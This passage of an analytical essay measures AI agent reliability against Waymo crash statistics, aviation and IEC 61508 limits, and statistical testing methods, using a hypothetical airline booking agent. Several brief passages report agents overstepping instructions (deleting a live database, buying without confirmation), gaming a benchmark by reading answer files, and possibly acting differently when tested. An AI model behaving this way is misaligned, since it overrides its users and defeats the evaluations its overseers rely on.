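The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary from place to place. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting.

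The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it measures how people currently drive rather than how safely a careful driver can. It is also loose by engineering standards. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, human drivers have about 4.2 serious crashes per million hours, which is about 40 times aviation's limit for a hazardous failure condition. Waymo's rate is about twice that limit. The aviation limit applies to a single failure condition, whereas the road figures include crashes that other drivers caused, but the gap still shows that beating human drivers is much easier than meeting an aircraft standard.

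*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Driverless-car companies report even minor scrapes that people would ignore, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

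According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but counts only crashes with injuries. The two San Francisco figures probably also differ because IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the places where it drives.

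IIHS could evaluate only Waymo because the other companies do not publish comparable mileage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that researchers cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

Neither comparison settles whether driverless cars kill fewer people. At the national average, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Philip Koopman, who also questioned aviation's billion-hour limit, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles. The company agrees that it has not driven far enough to report on fatal crashes separately. Koopman adds that most of Waymo's data comes from places with relatively good driving conditions. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road.

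People also disagree about which drivers to use as the benchmark. Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's for-hire cars. Miller (2026) rejects this claim in his newsletter, *Changing Lanes*. It looks weak to me too, since Waymo's published mileage includes none in New York and crash rates differ between cities. The human rate of serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. But professional drivers are a sensible comparison for a taxi service, and Waymo says no suitable public data on them exist.

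Waymo also combines the two treatments that Lohn describes. Before releasing a new version, it assesses the system against set criteria and makes a safety case, much as a software developer would. Afterwards it tracks the cars' record on the road, as a regulator might for a licensed driver. That record pools many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one.

### Comparing an agent with staff

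The airline would face similar problems if it compared its booking agent with its staff. It probably knows little about how often clerks make mistakes, because they correct many without telling anyone. If reviewers checked every conversation with the agent but learned of clerks' errors only from complaints, the agent would look worse relative to the clerks than it is.

Dividing the work between clerks and an agent can bias the comparison in the other direction. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and clerks get 1% of them wrong, while the remaining 10% are hard and clerks get 20% of those wrong. If the agent takes all the easy requests and gets 2% wrong, its error rate is lower than the 2.9% clerks had when they handled everything, and a tenth of the 20% they have when they handle only the hard requests. But the agent makes twice as many mistakes on the easy requests as the clerks did.

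Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison of coding agents with programmers has a similar weakness, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. The airline could randomly assign requests to clerks or the agent, then have reviewers grade the final bookings without knowing who made them. It should report severe failures separately, as Waymo does with serious injuries.

### Equal error rates and unequal risk

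Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out whether errors happen together. Suppose a new fare rule affects 50 requests a day, and 50 clerks each handle one. If each clerk has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the rule, one booking a day goes wrong on average, and the chance that more than five do is less than one in 1,000. If an agent handles all 50 requests with the same 2% chance, the average is still one. But the agent will either get all 50 bookings right or get all 50 wrong every day until someone notices. If it gets them wrong, the affected passengers may have to compete for the same few replacement seats.

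Such a failure is easier to spot than a single clerk's mistake, and the airline can fix it everywhere by changing one instruction. Lohn saw this advantage in being able to test a single system in depth. The advantage helps only if the airline notices the failure before many passengers have travelled.

Agents also work faster than people and may take on more work. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five times as far as human drivers to be in the same number of injury crashes. An agent that only matched the staff's error rate would have no such margin, so if easy online changes tripled the number of requests, failures would triple too. A clerk who needs three minutes for each cancellation can wrongly cancel at most 20 tickets in an hour, whereas an agent running many conversations at once could wrongly cancel hundreds. The airline could reduce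 this risk with ordinary software that limits how many tickets the agent may cancel in an hour.

Existing safeguards may not work as well for an agent, because their designers had human mistakes in mind. An "Are you sure?" prompt can stop a clerk who clicked on the wrong booking, but an agent that has misunderstood the passenger will probably confirm.

Liability also differs between people and agents. Lohn notes that doctors can face malpractice claims even after passing their exams, and that how this will work for AI is undecided. A clerk who might lose a job over a serious mistake has a reason to stop and ask when a request looks odd. An agent has no job to lose, so the airline or its suppliers must have the incentive to be careful. The cloud companies' service agreements give the suppliers little incentive because they do not cover wrong answers.

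The public may also hold a shared system to a stricter standard than the human average. Teoh and colleagues point to two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one in the other crash. Similar crashes by a human driver would not stop everyone else from driving.

The airline could still use methods from operator licensing. It could test each new version of the agent, have staff supervise its first few thousand changes, and withdraw its permission to cancel tickets after a serious mistake. But the airline would have to withdraw that permission from every copy of the agent at once, so it would need enough trained staff to take over the cancellations the same day.

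## How far measured agent reliability is from these scales

On demanding tests, the best current agents complete between about 40% and 80% of tasks, which is below one nine of reliability (90%).

### Benchmark results in nines

The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3%, or 0.2 nines, for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard is high because work that a client could partly use still counts as a failure if a professional would have done better.

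METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent has a given probability of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR runs each agent six times on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve relating task length to the probability of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

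A time horizon has a fixed number of nines by definition, which is 0.3 for a 50% horizon and 0.7 for an 80% horizon. As models improve, they reach the same number of nines on longer tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

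By early 2026, the best agents could do most of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at 50% success.

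The models did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has measured how often agents finish the work that its own researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for running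 finished models.

The table adds the most accurate agent in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers two benchmarks.

| Result | Success rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours, October 2026 | 35% | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2 to 4 hours, October 2026 | 46% | 0.3 |
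| OpenAI's checks on training runs | 79% | 0.7 |
| Most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker, 2026 | 80% | 0.7 |
| Booking agent (assumed) | 95% | 1.3 |
| Uptime in a typical service agreement | 99.9% | 3 |

These rates depend on task difficulty, so they do not estimate how well an agent would change airline bookings. A model that completes 46% of half-day research tasks may do very well on a request that takes a clerk three minutes.

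Benchmarks can also greatly overstate how well agents do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from other benchmarks to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. He compares this with data from inside two AI companies, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is smaller when he compares results for the same models, but the benchmark figure is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

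METR gives good reasons to expect a gap. Its original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. The gap may also arise partly because some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible, which Naam lists among the objections to his comparison. If 10% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks could shorten an 80% horizon considerably, but they would have to be common to explain a factor of 30.

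### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

A success rate does not measure whether an agent will do the same thing tomorrow, or whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customers who ask an airline's agent to change or cancel bookings or issue refunds. The other, GAIA, contains general research questions that require browsing the web and working with files.

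They defined twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | How Rabanser and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions and the cost |
| Robustness | 3 | Made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and reworded each request five ways |
| Predictability | 3 | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared this with the results |
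| Safety | 2 | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade the possible harm |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues found that this score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

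Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but several did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. On GAIA, though, they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. An airline would need an agent that could do this to decide which requests to pass to a clerk.

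### What the consistency score measures

For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, Rabanser and colleagues define

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average this over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. An error in the preprint's formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, and Princeton corrected it for the final version.

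An agent that always fails a task scores as high for outcome consistency as one that always completes it. The least accurate agent in the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the other agents.

The tracker's table does not list pass^k, the measure that τ-bench introduced for customer service, but we can recover pass^2 from the accuracy A and the consistency C. Expanding the square shows that the average of p² over tasks is

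(C + 4A − 1) / 4.

For the most accurate agent, A is 0.80 and C is 0.85. It succeeds on a given attempt 80% of the time and on two attempts in a row 76% of the time, or 75% after correcting for the small number of runs. If every task had the same chance of success, the agent would succeed on two attempts in a row 64% of the time.

So when this agent fails, a second attempt at the same task succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Inconsistency therefore explains a minority of its failures, and most come from tasks it rarely or never gets right. Making it perfectly consistent would not help much unless it also learned to do those tasks.

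### How small the gains are

The gains look small partly because of what the score includes. Robustness, one component, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so it had little room to improve. Overall scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, although accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%.

The overall score also leaves out safety, which improved much more. The most recent models broke far fewer rules. The least accurate agent in the tracker broke a rule on 33% of tasks, about 30 times the most accurate agent's 1%, but failed only about four times as many tasks. For an airline worried about wrongful cancellations, the drop in broken rules may matter more than the flat reliability score.

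The evidence is also limited. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks with errors, so a single τ-bench task accounts for nearly four percentage points. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools), and a different one could change the results. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, which may make those models look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

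Another problem with GAIA was that agents could find the answers. In the original set-up, the correct answer was in a file in a folder the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Princeton blocked both routes before the final tests.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would not need separate measures of reliability. The objection holds for consistency as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that succeeds on every task is perfectly consistent. Outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)², where A is the accuracy. That minimum is 0.36 at an accuracy of 80%, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. Measuring consistency is therefore much more informative for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time than for one with three nines, where it adds almost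 nothing.

The tracker gives the objection some further support. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores, though in a different order.

Even for more capable agents, however, the severity of failures still has to be measured. The booking agent gets 5% of requests wrong, and 0.2% of those failures are severe. If that share stayed the same, the airline could meet its budget of one severe failure in 100,000 requests by raising the success rate to 99.5%. But the share may rise if better models eliminate the easy mistakes before the dangerous ones, or fall if they eliminate the dangerous ones first, as the figures on broken rules suggest.

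The objection also doesn't address how to manage an agent in the meantime. An airline that uses an agent with a 95% success rate this year needs to know which 5% of tasks to check.

### Failed tasks and catastrophic failures

Comparisons between AI and certified systems predate AI agents. In 2020, the best image classifiers had accuracy rates in the upper 80s, in percent, on their first guess and in the upper 90s when any of five guesses could count. Lohn compared their error rates with the limits in safety standards. Aviation's loosest limit is one failure in 1,000 hours. To stay within it, a classifier would have had to wait more than 100 hours between pictures, or more than ten hours if allowed five guesses.

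A classifier with 88% accuracy that processes ten pictures a second makes about 4,300 errors an hour, roughly 4 million times that limit. Lohn concluded that AI faced a reliability problem more than a testing problem. He added that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts.

A more basic difficulty is that a wrong label is not necessarily dangerous. A car may kill someone if it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, but mistaking a spruce for a pine does no harm. The limits in IEC 61508 and aviation apply only to failures with stated consequences, so they should not be compared with an overall rate of wrong labels or of failed agent tasks.

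The booking agent shows how much this matters.

| What the airline counts | Failures per hour | Compared with the SIL 1 limit (10⁻⁵) | Compared with aviation's limit (10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request handled wrongly | 2.1 | 200,000 times | 2 billion times |
| Severe failures only | 0.004 | 400 times | 4 million times |

Counting every failure makes the agent look 500 times worse than counting only the severe ones. Even in the second row the comparison is loose, because neither standard limits failures whose only harm is that a passenger loses a seat. The ratios matter for an agent whose errors, at the same rate, could injure someone, such as one that orders medicines in a hospital.

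Reaching these limits by raising the overall success rate would be very hard for such an agent. With the booking agent's traffic and the same 0.2% share of severe failures, SIL 1 would require a success rate of about 99.99%, and aviation's limit would require nearly eight nines. No benchmark result in the first table reaches one nine, or 90%. Engineers would instead try to prevent the severe failures directly, as the airline's guard does.

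### What is known about severe failures in use

The one in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and there is little public data to check it against. Rabanser and colleagues mention three incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases show that severe failures happen, but to calculate a rate we would also need to know how many tasks the same agents completed without harm and how many failures nobody noticed or reported.

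Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they record every run but include too few. In the Princeton study's repeated trials, each agent attempted 191 tasks five times, for a total of 955 runs. If one run in 10,000 failed severely, we would expect about 0.1 severe failures in 955 runs. The study found that agents broke rules much more often than that, most commonly by making incorrect charges or refunds. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, though, and a refund that is a few dollars short is not comparable to a deleted database.

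Researchers can find more severe failures by designing situations that provoke them. This is a good way to discover what an agent might do and to compare two versions of it. It does not measure how often the agent fails in use, because the researchers decide how often the dangerous situation comes up.

Suppose testers write 100 conversations in which a passenger has two bookings and asks, ambiguously, to cancel "the Friday one". The agent cancels the wrong booking in three of them. If one real request in 500 is like this, the agent would make this mistake in 6 of every 100,000 requests, or 60 if one request in 50 is. The test doesn't show how common such requests are, and the airline can only learn that from its own traffic. To estimate the overall risk, it would also have to add up the risks from every other dangerous situation, including those the testers did not think of.

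An agent might behave differently if it suspects it is being tested than if it believes the passenger is real, which would make the 3% figure less reliable.

The best source would be operators' own records, if operators published the numbers of both severe failures and requests. Waymo publishes similar records for its cars, which let outsiders compare the cars with human drivers. For their records to be useful, agent operators would also have to state what they counted as severe and how they searched for failures that nobody complained about.

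### How fast the gap is closing

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who once led Tesla's work on self-driving software, describes progress in reliability as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine takes about the same work. Going from 90% to 99% would then be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, although the first step removes nine failures in every 100 tasks and the second removes fewer than one.

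METR's curves imply something similar. In a logistic curve drawn against the logarithm of task length, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a constant. The odds are the number of successes per failure. GPT-5's two horizons, 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, are about 2.45 doublings apart, and the odds rise from 1 to 4 between them. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds by

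4^(1/2.45) ≈ 1.76.

At high success rates, adding a nine multiplies the odds of success by about ten, which takes about 4.1 doublings of the time horizon. Newsroom America puts the doubling time in METR's original chart at four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest one. At those rates, an agent would gain a nine on tasks of a fixed length every 15 to 16 months. GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of 25-minute tasks in August 2025. If the curve relating success to task length has kept its shape and the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, the best models should succeed on about 98% of 25-minute tasks.

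How long a nine takes depends on the shape of the curve. If a model's 80% horizon were a fifteenth of its 50% horizon, instead of between a fifth and a sixth as with GPT-5, a nine would take about 26 months. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

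More seriously, the curve may not hold at 99.9%. METR makes only about 1,000 runs of each agent, which is too few to measure such rare failures. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But if an agent fails one request in 500 because it always misreads one fare rule, that failure may remain even as time horizons lengthen.

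OpenAI's internal figures provide a rough check on METR's trend. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, which raised the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85. At that pace the odds would grow tenfold in about 15 months, which agrees well with METR's trend. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better task selection may explain part of the rise. Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably and finds that the company's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

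Karpathy's rule is about how much work each nine takes, not how much time, so it fits either reading. AI companies now put far more money and computing power into their models than they did a few years ago, and nines could arrive faster as long as that effort keeps growing. If the effort levelled off, METR's trend would probably slow down even if each nine took no more work than the last.

If the booking agent gained a nine of reliability every 16 months, it would go from 95% to 99.9% in a little over two years. If severe failures also became ten times rarer every 16 months, the agent would reach the SIL 1 limit in about three and a half years and the aviation limit in about nine. The estimates for severe failures rest on a large assumption, since nobody has published a trend for such failures in use.

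Users may not see fewer failures from these gains, because people give agents longer and harder tasks as the agents improve. The success rate a research company sees could therefore stay near 50% for years while the agents become much more capable. The airline is in a better position, because changing a flight will be about as hard next year as it is now. It would lose that advantage if, with each new model, it also gave the agent work that staff now handle, such as group bookings, refund disputes and missed connections.

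## How much testing it takes to show that a target is met

Suppose the booking agent improved until it caused only one severe failure in 100,000 requests, the limit the airline set earlier. The airline would still need evidence of this, which would consist mostly of requests in which nothing went wrong.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails each request independently with probability p, the chance that it handles n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

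(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is very close to

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

| Limit on failures | Clean requests needed | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
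|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8.2 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 125 billion (3 billion hours) | 342,000 years |

Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million hours at SIL 1. This fits the same rule, since 3 divided by 3 million hours is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band.

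These times assume that someone checks every request. If staff review only 600 conversations a month, as in the earlier example, they will need almost 42 years to get through 300,000.

The test is also hard to pass. An agent that averaged one severe failure per 100,000 requests, exactly the limit, would have a 95% chance of causing at least one in 300,000 requests and failing the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. The airline could make the test easier to pass by allowing one failure, but it would then need about 474,000 requests for the same confidence.

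### Why testing cannot reach a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 explain why this arithmetic means testing cannot prove that a system meets aviation's limit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

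When a program fails during testing, programmers usually fix the bug and continue. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how dependable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program reached the required reliability, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

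Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In test data from a military-style command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

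Engineers who run several versions of a program and let them vote still need long tests to show that the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate for the system more than 300 times too low.

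Some people cite these results to defend aviation's practice of prescribing development methods, since nobody can demonstrate that the target is met anyway. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading. They want engineers to state how much confidence the evidence supports, even if it is limited, so that society can decide whether to accept the risk. I find their position more persuasive, because following good methods does not show how often the product fails. They also deny having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ on what testing can show, although other writers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

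According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three ignores everything the airline knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the results. If two numbers, a and b, describe those beliefs, then after a clean period t₀ the probability of another clean period of length t is

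R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a.

For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge (a = 1 and b = 0), this becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the chance that a clean period will be followed by another of at least the same length is one half. After 300 days without a severe failure, the airline should consider it as likely as not that the next 300 days will include one.

The formula also shows how earlier evidence reduces the testing needed. With a = 1, b has the same effect as clean running observed before the test. If the airline's other evidence were worth 200,000 clean requests, the airline would need only 100,000 more to support its limit of one in 100,000.

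The difficulty is justifying the 200,000. One possible source is the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If eight versions of an agent in a row met the target, that would thus give 90% confidence that the ninth does too. This assumes that someone had already shown that the first eight met it. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is unclear how much an old product's record should count for a new one.

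Mathematical proof can add much more assurance, but only about the property proved. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini could not name any class of real software problems for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. The machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries in October 2026 suggest that such problems now exist. If the airline had a proof that the guard checks ownership correctly, it would not need to test for cancellations of other passengers' tickets. It would still need to test for mistakes that depend on what the passenger meant.

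### Cheap, parallel runs

Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Such a system can build up centuries of experience in a short time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing to show a level of reliability that would take a flight computer over a million years to show. They did not expect this to help much, because systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check the answers.

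Agents come closer to this exception than flight computers do, because an operator can run thousands of copies at once. Suppose each test request takes three minutes and costs ten cents, the average cost implied by the model bill of $3,000 a month for 30,000 requests. With 1,000 copies running, the airline could complete 300,000 requests in 15 hours for $30,000. Showing that agents fail at most once in a million requests would take about six days and $300,000. Showing that they meet aviation's limit would still be impractical, because it would take about 700 years and $12.5 billion.

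Testing against a target of one in 100,000 therefore looks affordable, but the 300,000 runs have to be independent, resemble real requests and be done with the same agent the airline will use.

Repeating a few tasks many times does not meet the first condition. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had the same result on every run of about two-thirds of its two-hour tasks, so more runs of those tasks would have added almost no information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that, across METR's data, when a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that a standard curve predicts from task length.

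Suppose the airline reaches 300,000 runs by trying 3,000 different requests 100 times each. If the request entirely determines the outcome, the test counts as only 3,000 trials and supports a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000, whereas if chance determines it, all 300,000 runs count. Real agents are somewhere in between, so the airline should spend its money on new requests before repeats. It can take them from its own records, which contain 300,000 real requests for every ten months and are a better source than a language model asked to invent variations on a few themes.

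### Matching real use

A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use, and test cases have to match it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

When the target is strict, even a small mismatch between the tests and real requests can matter. Suppose group bookings make up 1% of real requests but only 0.1% of the airline's tests. A run of 300,000 tests without a failure would include 300 group bookings, enough to show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of them. In real traffic, failures at that rate would affect one request in 10,000, ten times the airline's limit. If the tests had matched real traffic, they would have included 3,000 group bookings, enough to show that failures on them stay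 within the limit.

If the airline knows the real mix, it can add more group bookings or give them more weight in the calculation. It cannot do this for a situation it has never recorded, such as a new kind of ticket or a storm that closes an airport it has just started flying to. Simulated passengers may also be more patient and consistent than real ones.

### Starting again after a change

A new version of the agent is a new system, and the old version's failure-free record may not apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes. Most reliability growth models assume that a fix either works or does nothing, but a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure that the fix caused.

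If the airline changes the model or its instructions every month, no version will handle more than about 30,000 live requests. Even a perfect record could only support a limit of one severe failure in 10,000 requests. The airline could make changes less often, or test each version offline before release, which would cost $30,000 each time for the stricter limit. It could also include some of the old evidence in the Bayesian calculation, but it would have to justify how much it used. Most of that evidence probably still applies after a spelling correction in the agent's instructions, but very little may apply after a change of model.

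### Faulty tests

Littlewood and Strigini note in their 2011 article that cheap computing now lets engineers simulate very large amounts of testing, so the bigger doubt may be whether the test equipment and the scoring are correct.

This doubt is justified for agents. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because they contained errors. If each of those errors had made a correct answer count as a failure, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set. When a share e of tests wrongly fail correct work, no agent can score above 1 − e. A test set with one such error in 1,000 tasks cannot show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, however many times the airline runs it.

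When a test wrongly marks a success as a failure, the error is fairly easy to repair at high success rates, because there are few failures and staff can inspect them all. If one test in 1,000 is faulty in this way, 3,000 tests will produce about three false failures. Recording a failure as a success is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look at the result. For example, a test might accept a booking on the wrong date. If staff inspect only the failures, they will miss the errors that raise the agent's score while correcting those that lower it.

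The airline should also inspect a random sample of the requests scored as successes, and plant some wrong bookings to see whether the scoring catches them. If the scoring misses half of all severe failures, 300,000 apparently clean requests support an upper limit of only one severe failure in 50,000 requests.

### Extending a curve from short tests

When failures are too rare to count, engineers can measure them where they are common, fit a curve and extend it. For agents, this usually means starting from the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and calculating how short a task must be for the agent to succeed 99% of the time.

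Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. He assumed that an agent has a constant failure rate, or hazard rate, per minute of the time a person would need for the task. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon a 70th, and the 99.9% horizon a 700th. This is what we would expect if a task were a chain of steps and an agent that failed at any step could not recover.

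Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, let the hazard change over the course of a task. He used a Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t / λ)^κ),

in which λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is larger and falls if it is smaller. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. With the same 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones.

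Ord accepted this result in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the 99% horizon is probably shorter than his first model implied. But Hamilton had also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, and each fitted better for seven models. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

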